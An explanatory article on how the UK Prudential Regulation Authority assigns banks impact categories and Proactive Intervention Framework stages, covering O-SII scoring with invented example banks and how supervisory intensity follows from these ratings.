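# Impact Categories and the Proactive Intervention Framework in UK Bank Supervision

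## What the Prudential Regulation Authority does and why it ranks banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of the United Kingdom's banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms. It gives every bank two ratings, an impact category based on how much damage the bank could do to the UK financial system and a stage in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) based on how close the bank is to failing. These ratings largely determine how closely supervisors watch a bank and how hard they push it to change. Governments that have begun to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, similarly have to decide which companies to watch most closely and when to increase their scrutiny of one.

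### Why banks are fragile

Depositors can ask a bank for their money back today, but the bank has lent that money as mortgages and business loans that borrowers repay over years or decades. Regulators call this maturity transformation. It lets savers keep ready access to their cash while borrowers get long loans, but no bank that does it could repay all its depositors at once.

Banks also operate with little money of their own. Capital is the money a bank's owners have invested or left in it, mostly shares and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with a bank's exposures, is 3.25% for major UK banks (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023). A bank at that minimum would have roughly £3.25 of capital for every £100 of assets and would owe the other £96.75. If its assets lost a thirtieth of their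 value, the owners' money would be gone. Healthy banks stay some way above the minimum because they must also hold buffers, but few other kinds of company borrow this much relative to their assets.

Liquidity, as distinct from capital, means having enough cash, or assets that the bank can quickly sell for cash, to pay what falls due. A solvent bank, one whose assets are worth more than its debts, can still run out of cash. If a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, each depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, whether or not the rumour is true. The bank pays out its cash, then has to sell loans in a hurry for less than they are worth, and the losses can make the rumour come true. The Bank of England's *The Prudential Regulation Authority* (Bailey, Breeden and Stevens, 2012) puts runs on solvent banks first among its reasons for having a prudential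 regulator.

Governments have two backstops against bank runs. Central banks lend to banks that are short of cash, and deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails. In the UK, a fund called the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) repays protected depositors up to a limit, and aims to repay most of them within seven days. Depositors who know that the fund will repay them have less reason to care what their bank does with the money, so the bank can take bigger risks without paying more to borrow. Economists call this moral hazard, and much of prudential regulation exists to contain it.

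### How one failure reaches other banks

The same Bank of England article describes what happens when an imaginary Bank A fails. Its customers lose access to their accounts and cannot pay rent or wages. Banks that lent to Bank A take losses. Depositors at banks with a similar business start to wonder whether theirs will fail next, and if enough of them withdraw their money, more customers lose their payment services.

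A bank's failure can also do damage through asset prices and lending, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA's approach to banking supervision* (2012), the full design paper for the new regulator. The failed bank's assets may be sold all at once, which pushes down the price of similar assets that healthy banks own. Lending falls because small companies that relied on the bank cannot easily raise money in the capital markets instead. A bank can also do harm while still in business, for instance by competing so aggressively that it encourages risky behaviour elsewhere.

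Much of this damage falls on people who never dealt with Bank A, so its owners have little reason to take it into account. They keep all the profit if a gamble succeeds, but limited liability means they can lose only their stake if it fails. Outsiders find a bank's assets hard to value, so even shareholders who want caution struggle to impose it on managers and traders who earn more from fast growth. When people expect the government to rescue a bank because its collapse would do too much harm, the bank's lenders also become less careful about its risks. That expectation is strongest for the banks that could do the most damage, which is one reason to identify them.

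### The PRA's objective and its place in the Bank of England

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended, gives the PRA the general objective of promoting the safety and soundness of the firms it regulates. The PRA must pursue this mainly by seeking to ensure that firms do business without harming the stability of the UK financial system, and to minimise the harm that a firm's failure could do to that stability. For insurers, it has a further objective of helping to protect policyholders. As secondary objectives, the PRA must, as far as it reasonably can, facilitate competition and, under a 2023 Act, the international competitiveness and growth of the UK economy.

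The PRA began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England and has been part of the same legal entity since March 2017 (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The Prudential Regulation Committee makes the PRA's most important decisions. The Governor of the Bank chairs the committee, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints at least six of its twelve members. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and can give the PRA directions.

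The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It also supervises the financial soundness of firms outside the PRA's remit, such as asset managers. Banks answer to both regulators. When a bank owes customers compensation for past misconduct, the FCA monitors how the bank compensates them, while the PRA assesses how the cost will affect the bank's capital and profits.

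### Why the PRA lets banks fail

The PRA does not try to prevent every bank failure. The law does not require it to, and the PRA says it does not seek to run a "zero-failure regime". Its reason is again moral hazard. If the state always rescued banks and their creditors, owners and lenders would come to expect it, banks would take more risk, and the next crisis would be more likely. Public money would also cover private losses.

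The aim is for banks that fail to do so in an orderly way. In a resolution, the Bank of England manages a failing bank so that essential services continue without public money. The Bank can make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses, or transfer the business to a buyer. A small bank can usually go through an insolvency procedure instead, in which the FSCS repays its depositors or a liquidator moves their accounts to another bank.

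The Bank of England acknowledged in 2012 that this position has limits, because every bank failure does some harm and nobody can be certain beforehand that a bank will fail without damaging the system. The PRA therefore expects some resilience from every firm, however small. The legal minimum is set by the Threshold Conditions, which a firm must meet at all times to keep its permission to do business. A bank must conduct its business prudently, with appropriate capital, liquidity and staff. It must be "fit and proper" and, if it is a UK company, have its head office in the UK. It must also be capable of being supervised effectively. A bank whose products or group structure are too tangled for supervisors to follow can breach this condition, no matter how much capital it has.

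The PRA can reasonably rank banks because it also accepts that some will fail. If it had a duty to save every firm, it would have to watch a village credit union as closely as a global bank. Even at the start, it had too many firms to do that. According to the 2012 design paper, the PRA would supervise about a thousand deposit-takers, made up of some 330 banks, 50 building societies and 600 credit unions. In the year to February 2026, it cut its budgeted headcount by 55 posts, or 4%.

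### Two questions and two scales

The PRA assesses how much harm a bank could do and how close the bank is to failing, and it records the two assessments on separate scales.

| | Impact category | PIF stage |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much harm could this bank do to the UK financial system? | How close is this bank to failing? |
| Grades | 1 to 4 (1 to 5 before 2023) | 1 to 5 |
| Most serious grade | 1 | 5 |
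| Does the bank learn its grade? | Yes | Not routinely |

A higher impact category number means a bank matters less to the financial system, whereas a higher PIF stage number means it is closer to failure. A Category 4 bank at stage 4, for example, matters little to the system and is close to collapse. The PIF has five stages. The PRA also had five impact categories until 2023, when it moved to four, so accounts that mention five categories describe the earlier years.

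Supervisors assign a bank's stage according to how close it is to failure, which they judge from matters such as capital, liquidity, management and the business model. They do not consider the bank's importance, so a large bank and a small one that are equally close to failing belong at the same stage. The PRA considers importance and stage together only when it decides how much supervision a bank should get. It then also considers resolvability, meaning how confident the authorities are that the bank could fail in an orderly way.

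### The method the PRA inherited

British regulators were grading firms by risk well before the PRA existed. Its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was a single regulator for both soundness and conduct. It launched the Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating Framework (ARROW) in January 2001 and used a revised version for assessments from March 2006, as Devine recounted in *Arrow II* (2006). The FSA calculated risk by multiplying the impact a problem would have by the probability that it would occur. *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*, a trade-press summary from Professional Adviser, lists the four resulting ratings as low, medium low, medium high and high. The rating determined how intensively the FSA responded.

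In most of its work, the FSA used a firm's size as a stand-in for its impact. It had eight staff on HSBC and a dedicated supervisor for each of the 1,000 largest firms, and it dealt with the rest mostly by letter and through a call centre. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported these details in *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007), which was largely favourable. It asked the FSA to plot staff hours against risk for the three years to October 2006, found a fairly strong correlation, and concluded that the FSA appeared to be allocating its resources effectively.

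That conclusion relied on the FSA's own risk ratings. The chart was evidence that effort followed the ratings, but not that the ratings were right. Of the FSA supervisors who answered the National Audit Office's survey, nearly 80% thought that the FSA usually identified the key risks, but only 46% thought that it usually put its resources in the right place to deal with them. The report came out in April 2007, and by September depositors were queuing outside Northern Rock, a mortgage bank the FSA supervised.

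Multiplying impact by probability also has a weakness that better data would not fix. A giant bank whose failure would do 100 units of harm and has a 1% chance of occurring gets a score of 1, the same as a small lender whose failure would do 2 units of harm and has a 50% chance. Yet the giant bank needs a permanent team and a detailed plan for its collapse, while the small lender needs immediate intervention. The FSA estimated impact and probability separately before combining them, but a supervisor who saw only the final rating could not tell the two cases apart.

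After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the government decided to break up the FSA, and the Chancellor proposed this in a 2010 speech. The Bank of England and the FSA published a first paper on banking supervision in May 2011. They presented it the same day to chief executives and senior managers of the firms the PRA would supervise, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Prudential Regulation Authority FSA and BoE publish further details* (2011). The Bank of England and FSA's *Our approach to insurance supervision* (2011) followed in June, when officials still expected the PRA to exist by the end of 2012. Fuller versions of both papers appeared in October 2012, and the banking one contained the original five impact categories and the PIF. The new system came into force in April 2013 under the Financial Services Act 2012 (Bank of England, *Quarterly Bulletin*, 2013).

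The PRA inherited the FSA's detailed prudential policies. Both parts of the FSA's old formula are still recognisable, but each now has its own scale. The PRA also defines impact more narrowly for banks, as harm to the stability of the financial system. The FSA had counted harm to market confidence, consumers, the fight against financial crime and public understanding of finance.

### The principles behind the ratings

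In 2012 the designers of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) described its supervision as judgement-based, forward-looking and focused on key risks, and the PRA used much the same words in June 2026. Katharine Braddick became chief executive in July 2026. Norman (2026) reported in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* that she had named resilience, growth, innovation and transparency as the priorities for the next ten years.

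Focusing on key risks means supervisors spend their time on the firms and problems that most threaten the financial system, and accept knowing less about the others. Credit unions are the clearest example. In the first edition of its approach document, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2013) justified supervising them less intensively by saying that they are small and simple and have few ties to other firms.

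To be forward-looking, supervisors have to assess a bank against both present dangers and those that could plausibly arise later, and step in early. Intervening early is hard because the bank usually still meets its legal requirements and its managers see nothing wrong. The PRA therefore asks firms to raise possible problems themselves, and promises to respond proportionately when they do.

The PRA relies on judgement because its supervisors have to look ahead, and no rule can measure a loss that has not happened yet. Its designers also doubted that detailed rules would be enough in so complex a system, and they had seen that firms could follow the letter of a rule while hiding the risk it was meant to catch. The PRA admits that supervisors using judgement will sometimes be wrong. Its main safeguards are to involve its most senior staff in major decisions and to have people outside the supervision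 team review the team's conclusions. Banks can argue their case before a decision, but the PRA warns them not to treat the relationship as a negotiation.

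## Placing a bank in an impact category

Supervisors begin assessing any bank by considering its potential impact, the harm that its impact category measures. In the July 2023 edition of its approach document, the Prudential Regulation Authority specified that operational stress, as well as financial stress, can lead a bank to cause this harm. For example, a large bank whose payment systems break down for a week can cause serious disruption without losing any capital.

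### The procedure

Banks regularly send the PRA regulatory returns, which are standardised data about their deposits, loans, trading and other business. The PRA uses these returns to calculate a score, which gives an "indicated" category (called the "suggested" category before 2023). The bank's supervisors then check this category against qualitative evidence, meaning what they know about the bank that its returns do not show, before deciding its category.

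The PRA reviews the categories every year, according to the 2023 document. In January 2026 the Bank of England announced that the PRA was moving from an annual to a two-year supervisory cycle. It is unclear whether the category review will also move to every two years. The PRA tells each bank its category, which gives the bank a rough idea of how much attention to expect.

The score depends on the accuracy of banks' regulatory returns. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to chief executives, PRA directors Bailey and Woods (2023) complained about the quality of these returns. Outside experts reviewing banks' regulatory reporting for the PRA over several years had repeatedly found weak controls over the data. If a bank close to a boundary misreports its deposits, the calculation could put it in the wrong category, so the supervisors' check is useful even when the formula is sound.

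### What makes a bank matter

Each category definition refers to a firm's size, interconnectedness, complexity and business type. The PRA also considers substitutability, or how easily customers could get the same service from another provider.

Size is the simplest of these. If a bank with ten million current accounts closes, ten million people may be unable to pay their rent. The closure of a bank with ten thousand accounts can cause each customer the same distress, but it will barely affect the economy.

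Interconnectedness concerns a bank's links with other financial firms. Two banks with £20 billion of assets each can differ widely in these links. One might take savings from households and lend them out as mortgages, while the other borrows from other banks and trades derivatives with them. If the second bank fails, other banks lose money directly, and some of them may then be in trouble themselves.

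A complex bank is hard to wind up if it fails. An administrator can fairly easily understand a building society with a single legal entity and a book of ordinary mortgages, but a group with hundreds of subsidiaries that lend to and guarantee one another is harder to understand. Its creditors may wait months to learn what they have lost.

A firm's type of business can put it in Category 1, the highest impact category, even if the public has never heard of it. HSF Kramer's *PRA business plan 2018/19* (2018), a law firm's summary of the PRA's plans, mentions "Category 1 investment banking subsidiaries with material trading activities". These firms matter because of their role in financial markets. The PRA was then completing a project on how they could wind down their trading while still solvent.

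A bank's potential impact may be lower if its customers can easily switch to other providers. If a lender with 2% of the mortgage market closes, new borrowers can go to its competitors. Pension funds that rely on a specialist bank to hold their shares and bonds may find it much harder to move. The PRA also considers whether substitutes would still be available in a crisis, when competitors may be cutting back their lending.

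A bank cannot lower its potential impact by being well run. The PRA counts potential impact as part of a bank's gross risk and assesses management, capital, liquidity and resolvability separately, as mitigating factors. A very large bank with excellent managers and a convincing plan for handling its failure would still belong in Category 1.

### From five categories to four

The change took effect in January 2023. Under both the old and new definitions, the categories differ mainly in how much disruption a firm could cause to the UK financial system by failing or by doing business unsafely.

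| Disruption the firm could cause | Category from 2013 to 2022 | Category since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very significant, with effects on the wider economy | 1 | 1 |
| Some, with effects on the wider economy | 2 | 2 |
| Minor | 3 | 3 |
| Very little on its own | 4 | No separate category |
| Almost none on its own | 5 | 4 |

The PRA left the first three definitions almost unchanged and combined the wording of the last two. The new Category 4 takes the phrase "almost no capacity individually" from the old Category 5, and the warning that difficulties across a whole sector "have the potential to generate disruption" from the old Category 4. This replaced the old Category 5's weaker warning that such difficulties "may have the potential to generate some disruption". On paper, the PRA now takes the danger of many small firms failing together a little more seriously. It gives the "small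 banks" crisis of the 1990s as its example of this danger.

It is unclear from the new definitions where the firms in the old Category 4 were placed. Most of them presumably joined the old Category 5 firms in the new Category 4, but a firm with "very little" capacity to cause disruption could also have moved up to Category 3, which is defined by "minor" capacity. A bank that stayed in Category 4 moved from the second-lowest group to the lowest, so categories from before and after 2023 are not directly comparable.

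Earlier changes were smaller. In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) used the same five categories for insurers, with an additional test for each category based on harm to policyholders. By March 2016 the PRA had taken insurers out of the banking document and changed one word in Category 3. The 2013 definition covered firms that could cause minor disruption "and" whose sector could cause disruption if it got into difficulty, which a reader could take as two conditions. The 2016 version replaced "and" with "but", so it described firms that matter little individually and more as a group. The *PRA business plan 2018/19* (2018) still had five categories, and the PRA still assigned firms to them using both quantitative and qualitative analysis.

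The PRA gave few reasons for dropping a category. Bailey and Sam Woods described the change as part of a wider effort to strengthen supervision, alongside refinements to the PRA's risk assessment framework. In the foreword to the 2023 approach document, Woods, then the chief executive, wrote that the updated frameworks could "better accommodate the risks we now face". In the PRA's 2022/23 annual report, he also referred to more consistent supervision across firms, but did not connect this to the categories.

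An earlier strategic review may help explain the move from five categories to four. In the *PRA business plan 2021/22*, the Prudential Regulation Authority's chief executive said the review had identified a need to target resources better and to "smooth out any unintended variations in supervisory approaches". Fewer categories would help with both, because supervisors would have one fewer boundary to draw and one fewer standard of treatment to keep consistent. This is an inference, however, and none of these statements explains why four categories are better than five.

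The July 2023 document appears to be the current edition, because the PRA still cited it for the definition of Category 1 in *The PRA's approach to identifying other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs)* (2026).

No official count of the firms in each of the four categories appears to be public. The October 2012 plans for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) included publishing these numbers, and in April 2013 the PRA repeated that it intended to do so in its annual report. The 2016 edition no longer included this commitment. The lowest category certainly contains many firms, since it consists mainly of credit unions and the PRA supervises many hundreds of them.

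### How a score works

The PRA's approach document does not include the formula for the categories. The closest published equivalent is the PRA's method for identifying "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs), which are banks and investment firms that matter greatly to the UK economy. The word "other" distinguishes them from institutions that matter to the global financial system.

In its 2015 consultation paper on identifying O-SIIs, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed using the scoring method from its potential impact framework to help choose them, so that the list would broadly match Category 1. The method covers six activities, the same six that the PRA named in 2013 as the critical functions firms provide to the economy. The O-SII and potential impact methods may now differ, because the PRA updated the O-SII indicators and weights in *Amendments to the PRA's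 approach to identifying other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs)* (2022), and it is unclear whether it changed its internal formula to match. The O-SII method also has a single cut-off, close to the line between Category 1 and the lower categories, so it doesn't show where Category 2 ends and Category 3 begins.

These are the indicators and weights in the July 2026 version:

| Activity | Weight of activity | Indicators, with their weights within the activity |
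|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 150% | Retail deposits (44%), retail lending (23%), number of retail customers (33%) |
| Corporate banking | 100% | Corporate deposits (40%), corporate lending (60%) |
| Intra-financial banking | 100% | Liabilities to other financial firms (50%), claims on them (50%) |
| Payment, settlement and clearing | 100% | Daily value of transactions through CHAPS, Bacs, CREST, LCH and Faster Payments (20% each) |
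| Custody | 100% | Assets held in custody for clients (100%) |
| Investment banking | 100% | Trading assets (33%), trading liabilities (33%), volume of debt instruments traded (34%) |

CHAPS handles large same-day payments, Bacs handles direct debits and most salaries, and Faster Payments handles everyday transfers between accounts. CREST settles trades in shares and government bonds, and LCH is a clearing house that stands between the two sides of a trade.

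Under the PRA's own method, a bank's size counts only through its share of particular services. Total assets, the usual measure of size, are not among the indicators. Until 2022 the PRA also used a European scoring method that gave total assets a quarter of the weight.

To score a bank, the PRA divides the bank's figure for each indicator by the total for all institutions in scope. The total includes estimates for the UK branches of foreign banks, although the PRA does not score the branches themselves. The PRA expresses the resulting share in basis points, so a 1% share becomes 100. It then uses the weights in the table to average the indicators within each activity, and then to average the six activities.

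The PRA describes the final score as a weighted average market share. The activity weights add up to 650%, so the calculation is:

Overall score = (1.5 × retail + corporate + intra-financial + payments + custody + investment banking) ÷ 6.5

The PRA expects to designate a firm as an O-SII if it scores more than 100 basis points, equivalent to an average market share of 1%.

Two invented banks show how this works. Wexmoor is a high-street bank with 2.5% of the country's retail deposits, 4% of retail lending and 2% of retail customers. Its retail score is 0.44 × 250 + 0.23 × 400 + 0.33 × 200 = 268. It has 1% of corporate deposits, 1% of corporate lending, and 0.2% of the liabilities and claims between financial firms. It handles 1.4% of Bacs payments and 1.6% of Faster Payments, but does not use the other three payment systems.

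Thornquay, another invented bank, looks after shares and bonds for pension funds and has no retail customers. It holds 8% of custody assets and handles 5% of CREST transactions and 1% of CHAPS payments. It has 0.5% of intra-financial liabilities, 0.3% of intra-financial claims and 0.5% of corporate deposits, and it makes no corporate loans.

| Score in basis points | Wexmoor (invented) | Thornquay (invented) |
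|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 268 | 0 |
| Corporate banking | 100 | 20 |
| Intra-financial banking | 20 | 40 |
| Payment, settlement and clearing | 60 | 120 |
| Custody | 0 | 800 |
| Investment banking | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 582 | 980 |
| Overall score (sum ÷ 6.5) | 90 | 151 |

Thornquay is well above the 100-point threshold and Wexmoor is below it, although far more people would notice if Wexmoor closed. Custody alone gives Thornquay 123 points. A bank that offered only custody would need about 6.5% of the market to reach 100, while a purely retail bank would need about 4.3%, because retail banking has the larger weight. Wexmoor's retail share is below 4.3%, and its modest shares in other markets still leave its total slightly below 100.

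### Where supervisors might override the score

The PRA could still put Wexmoor on the list with 90 points, because it can designate a firm that scores just below 100 if it judges the firm to be systemically important to the UK economy. If most of Wexmoor's customers lived in Northern Ireland, and it provided a third of all current accounts there, its failure would hurt that region more than its national market share suggests. Market share can also understate a bank's importance to one industry, as with Silicon Valley Bank UK and technology companies.

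Thornquay's score is harder to argue down. The PRA combines scores with judgement and only "expects" to designate firms above 100, but it names just one exception, for firms that exceed 100 solely because of business done through UK branches of foreign companies. Supervisors choosing an impact category can also consider substitutability. If most of Thornquay's clients already had a second custodian ready to take over, supervisors would have a reason to treat its failure as less disruptive than its 8% share implies.

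Corporate structure can also distort the scores. The PRA normally scores all of a group's UK business together, but some foreign groups own several UK subsidiaries without a common UK parent. If one of these subsidiaries is an O-SII and depends on a smaller sister company, the PRA can designate the sister company too, whatever its score.

Contagion through fear is the hardest effect to score because none of the PRA's indicators measures how similar one bank is to another, so supervisors have to spot the similarities themselves. Trouble at a lender with a tiny market share might start runs on a dozen others because they all finance the same kind of property in the same way.

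### Other size tests

O-SII status is the test closest to Category 1, but the two differ. The PRA publishes the names of O-SIIs at least once every two years, whereas it tells each firm its impact category individually. The PRA also cannot legally designate the UK branch of a foreign bank as an O-SII, although it does assess the potential impact of branches. This exclusion is large in a centre like London. In 2018, branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks held more than half of the UK banking sector's assets.

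When the PRA used five impact categories, it defined non-systemic banks as those that are not O-SIIs and said they were "mainly" in Categories 2 to 5, according to PRA wording reproduced by the information service Better Regulation. A Category 2 bank could therefore be officially non-systemic and still have the capacity to cause "some" disruption to the financial system.

Some, but not all, O-SIIs must hold an extra capital buffer. The buffer can apply to ring-fenced banks, large building societies, and other UK deposit-takers that hold more than £35 billion of core deposits and do little trading. Its size depends on a bank's UK leverage exposure (a broad measure of its assets and commitments), not its O-SII score. In the July edition of the *PRA Regulatory Digest* (2026), the PRA clarified that it could release these buffers if the whole system came under stress.

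A separate list covers global systemically important institutions (G-SIIs). Wraight (2026) reported in *PRA keeps HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered on G-SII list* that all three banks had lower scores in November 2026 but their buffers were unchanged. The list measures importance to the world's financial system, so a British bank that does most of its business abroad could rank higher there than in a domestic assessment.

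Ring-fencing is a legal requirement for large banking groups to put everyday services such as deposits, payments and overdrafts into a separate bank, protected from the rest of the group. It applies to groups with more than £35 billion of core deposits, which come mostly from individuals and small businesses. The threshold was £25 billion in 2015. An investment bank with no core deposits can be in Category 1 and have nothing to ring-fence. The PRA has extra powers over groups that contain a ring-fenced bank, and can force them to restructure.

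At the other end of the scale, the small domestic deposit taker regime offers simpler rules to banks and building societies that are neither systemically important nor internationally active. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed an early version in 2022, it planned to exempt these firms from its version of Basel 3.1, the latest international capital standards, but to let them apply the standards if they preferred. Banks therefore have some choice about which rules they follow, whereas the PRA decides their impact category. The criteria also differ, so a small bank that lends mainly abroad might be in Category 4 but not qualify for the simpler rules.

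Banks think there are too many thresholds. UK Finance (2023), the industry's trade body, asked for the Bank of England's "multi layered threshold regime" to be simplified. The Bank may begin to require extra loss-absorbing capital and debt, in case a bank goes into resolution, once that bank has £15 billion of total assets. UK Finance also wanted to raise this threshold to £20 billion.

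## Deciding how much supervision each category gets

A bank's impact category largely determines how much supervisory time it gets from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which has few staff for the number of firms it regulates. In its business plan for 2026/27, the PRA (2026) counted 1,254 regulated firms at the start of the year and budgeted for the equivalent of 1,385 full-time staff, or about 1.1 per firm. Only some of these staff supervise banks, as others write rules, process applications or supervise insurers.

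### Firms, staff and money

Insurers make up 568 of these firms. The other 686 are 352 credit unions, 284 banks, 42 building societies and 8 large investment firms. If the PRA divided its supervisors equally among the 686, credit unions would get about half of them. Yet credit unions have only £4.9 billion of assets in total, an average of about £14 million each. Sam Woods, then the PRA's chief executive, gave MPs the £4.9 billion figure in January 2026, in a hearing published as the Treasury Committee's *Work of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026). He also told them that a bank is clearly systemic once it has more than about £50 billion of assets, roughly ten times the credit unions' combined total.

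Woods told the MPs that when Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in the financial crisis, it was the biggest bank in the world and "basically two people" were supervising it, which is now the PRA's job. He said that roughly 20 people do that job for HSBC today. There is no perfect number, he said, but two is too few.

The business plan does not break down the PRA's staff by impact category, so readers cannot tell what share work on Category 1 banks. The International Monetary Fund is due to assess the UK financial sector during 2026/27 and may provide an outside view of the PRA's resources. The PRA expects the results in mid-2027.

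The PRA's provisional budget for 2026/27 is £347 million, 1% less than the year before, and regulated firms pay for all of it through fees. The PRA's headcount is falling by 9% from 1,527. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Woods (2026) described this as part of wider savings at the Bank of England, which is investing in technology. In 2026/27, the PRA plans to give supervisors a new internal platform that brings their information and analysis together.

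Parliament tried to prevent a repeat of the thinly staffed supervision of RBS by requiring the Prudential Regulation Committee to tell the Chancellor every year whether the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has adequate resources. The committee concluded in its annual report that resources were adequate in the year to February 2026, but the PRA acknowledged in the same report that tighter resources had made it more important to choose priorities well. The committee also adopts the PRA's budget, so it is partly judging its own decision.

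### What supervisors do at a bank

The PRA calls its regular checks on firms "core assurance". Every firm gets some of these checks, and firms with higher potential impact get more frequent and detailed ones. Some checks cover a single firm, and others cover the same risk across a group of similar firms. For example, the PRA asked all firms to assess themselves against its expectations on climate risk by mid-2026. David Bailey, its head of policy, told the Treasury Committee that supervisors would then check a sample of firms, as they usually do with new expectations.

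Much of the work at an individual bank is business-model analysis, in which supervisors examine how the bank makes money, what risks it takes and where its funding comes from. At a bank that could do little damage, supervisors may only compare its figures with those of similar banks and look into anything unusual. At a more important bank, they also study what drives its profits, the targets it sets its staff and the assumptions in its forecasts. They then make their own projection of whether the bank can achieve its plans.

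Suppose a bank plans to double its car loans in three years and expects losses to stay at 1% a year. Supervisors might find that rival lenders lost 3% when they grew that quickly. The supervisors could ask the bank to hold more capital or improve its checks on borrowers. If they believe this would still leave too much risk, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the bank to change the plan.

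Supervisors also inspect banks on site. An inspection usually covers a narrow area, such as one trading desk or the way a bank values assets that rarely trade. Supervisors and risk specialists interview staff, read internal documents and test whether the bank's controls work. They want to know whether the controls would stop a fraud large enough to threaten the bank, and do not try to find every fraud. If they trust the bank's internal auditors, they may rely on the auditors' work and do less testing themselves.

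The PRA can also order a skilled person report, a review by an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The expert may diagnose a problem, track a known risk, prevent a risk from causing losses or help repair the damage. The PRA orders these reports for banks in all four impact categories and at every PIF stage, so a bank under review has not necessarily broken a rule.

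In July 2023 the PRA said that it was using skilled person reports more than before, especially at the most significant firms. But it ordered only 14 in the year to February 2026, down from 28 the year before, and their estimated cost to firms fell from £22.2 million to £7.0 million. The PRA said that the number varies from year to year and that reviews of regulatory reporting had become cheaper. One low year does not establish a trend, but with 14 reports among some 1,250 firms, most banks will rarely be subject to one.

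Boards and individual directors should expect regular discussions with supervisors, who concentrate on the risks that could affect financial stability. The PRA also speaks to banks' external auditors. It must by law meet at least once a year with the auditor of each firm that is important to the stability of the financial system. The PRA had to hold such meetings for 38 firms in the year to February 2026 and did so for all of them.

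### Supervising credit unions by computer

Most credit unions are in Category 4, and the PRA supervises them as a portfolio. Software analyses their regulatory returns and flags unusual figures and trends. Supervisors generally look at a credit union individually only after an alert, or when they learn of a problem another way, such as during a visit. They assess the rest each year in large groups of similar firms.

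A low-impact credit union has no named supervisor and contacts the PRA through a central enquiries service. The PRA can inspect it at any time but has no fixed schedule for visits. It does not usually set capital and liquidity guidance for individual credit unions, which follow standard minimum requirements instead. Low-impact credit unions do not need full recovery and resolution plans, but they must keep records that would let the FSCS repay depositors quickly.

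This saves a great deal of time, but it depends on accurate returns. A credit union that has lent recklessly and recorded the loans as sound may not trigger an alert until borrowers stop paying. The PRA accepts this risk because one such failure would barely affect the financial system. It supervises a credit union more intensively if the failure could spread to other firms, for instance because the credit union has uninsured depositors.

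### The Periodic Summary Meeting

Supervisors bring their findings together at a Periodic Summary Meeting (PSM), which the bank does not attend. There, the PRA discusses the main risks facing the bank, agrees a supervisory strategy and decides what the bank needs to fix. It also settles its guidance on how much capital and liquidity the bank should have.

Risk specialists, independent advisers and others who do not supervise the bank day to day review the team's assessment. A team that has worked with the same managers at the bank for several years may have come to trust them too much, and outsiders are more likely to notice. The PRA also limits this risk by moving managers in its supervision teams to other work after at most five years. Banks, however, worry that supervisors change too often, and the House of Lords committee had asked the PRA to address reports of this.

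The Prudential Regulation Committee, chaired by the Governor of the Bank of England, may also review the assessment, depending on the bank's impact category. The PRA does not specify which categories qualify, but a dispute over a Category 1 bank's capital could reach the committee, while PRA staff would normally decide the same dispute at a small bank.

After the PSM, the PRA writes to most banks about their own greatest risks and the action it requires. Firms with the lowest potential impact get a standard letter about issues common to their peer group, unless supervisors have found a specific problem. The directors of a small bank may therefore learn little about the PRA's view of their own bank.

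The bank must respond by naming a senior manager responsible for each key risk and action in the letter. The PRA tells the board when and how it will check that the work is complete. It may also ask how success or failure will affect that manager's pay. For example, if the PRA found that a bank's directors had never decided how long its payment systems could safely be out of action, it might expect them to set a limit and revise their plans for keeping the business running. One executive would be responsible for this work.

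### How the factors combine

The PRA says that the intensity of supervision depends mainly on a firm's potential impact, its closeness to failure, its resolvability and the PRA's own legal obligations, and to a lesser extent on the type and complexity of the business. The PRA publishes no formula for combining these factors and describes its approach as "not formulaic". Four invented banks show how potential impact and closeness to failure might interact.

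| Invented bank | Impact category | PIF stage | Likely supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderbridge | 1 | 1 | A permanent team, detailed business-model analysis and regular meetings with directors, even though the bank is healthy |
| Oldmere | 1 | 3 | All of the above, plus urgent demands for change, heavy involvement of senior PRA staff and detailed preparation for failure |
| Fennick | 4 | 1 | Monitoring through regulatory returns, comparison with similar banks and a standard letter |
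| Pellbrook | 4 | 3 | Individual attention, a letter about its own problems and preparation for the FSCS to repay depositors |

Pellbrook is much closer to failure than Calderbridge, but Calderbridge may still take up more of the PRA's time. Supervisors need years to understand a very large bank and plan for its collapse, so they have to start before it is in trouble. But Pellbrook's problems can cause a much larger change in its own supervision. A bank that used to get a standard letter may suddenly have supervisors asking for figures every week.

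Resolvability could change how supervisors treat Pellbrook. The FSCS limit is now £120,000 per depositor. If nearly all of Pellbrook's customers have less than that and its records are accurate, they could get their money back within days of its failure. If many of its customers are companies with millions on deposit, its failure could leave them unable to pay staff and suppliers. Supervisors would then have more reason to intervene forcefully, even with the bank's capital and PIF stage unchanged.

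The law can require the PRA to do more work on a bank even if it is sound and resolvable. If Calderbridge is ring-fenced, the PRA has to supervise it against extra requirements and report publicly each year on whether ring-fenced banks comply. The law can also limit what supervisors do. The UK branch of a foreign bank has no capital or board of its own, so the PRA must rely partly on the supervisor in the bank's home country, however important the branch is to London's markets.

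### Fewer formal reviews from 2026

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) used to hold a Periodic Summary Meeting (PSM) for most large firms every year. It had already moved some firms to a two-year cycle before 2026, and in January 2026 it announced that larger firms would begin moving to that cycle from 1 March. All firms will eventually be on the two-year cycle, and supervisors are telling each firm when its next PSM will be.

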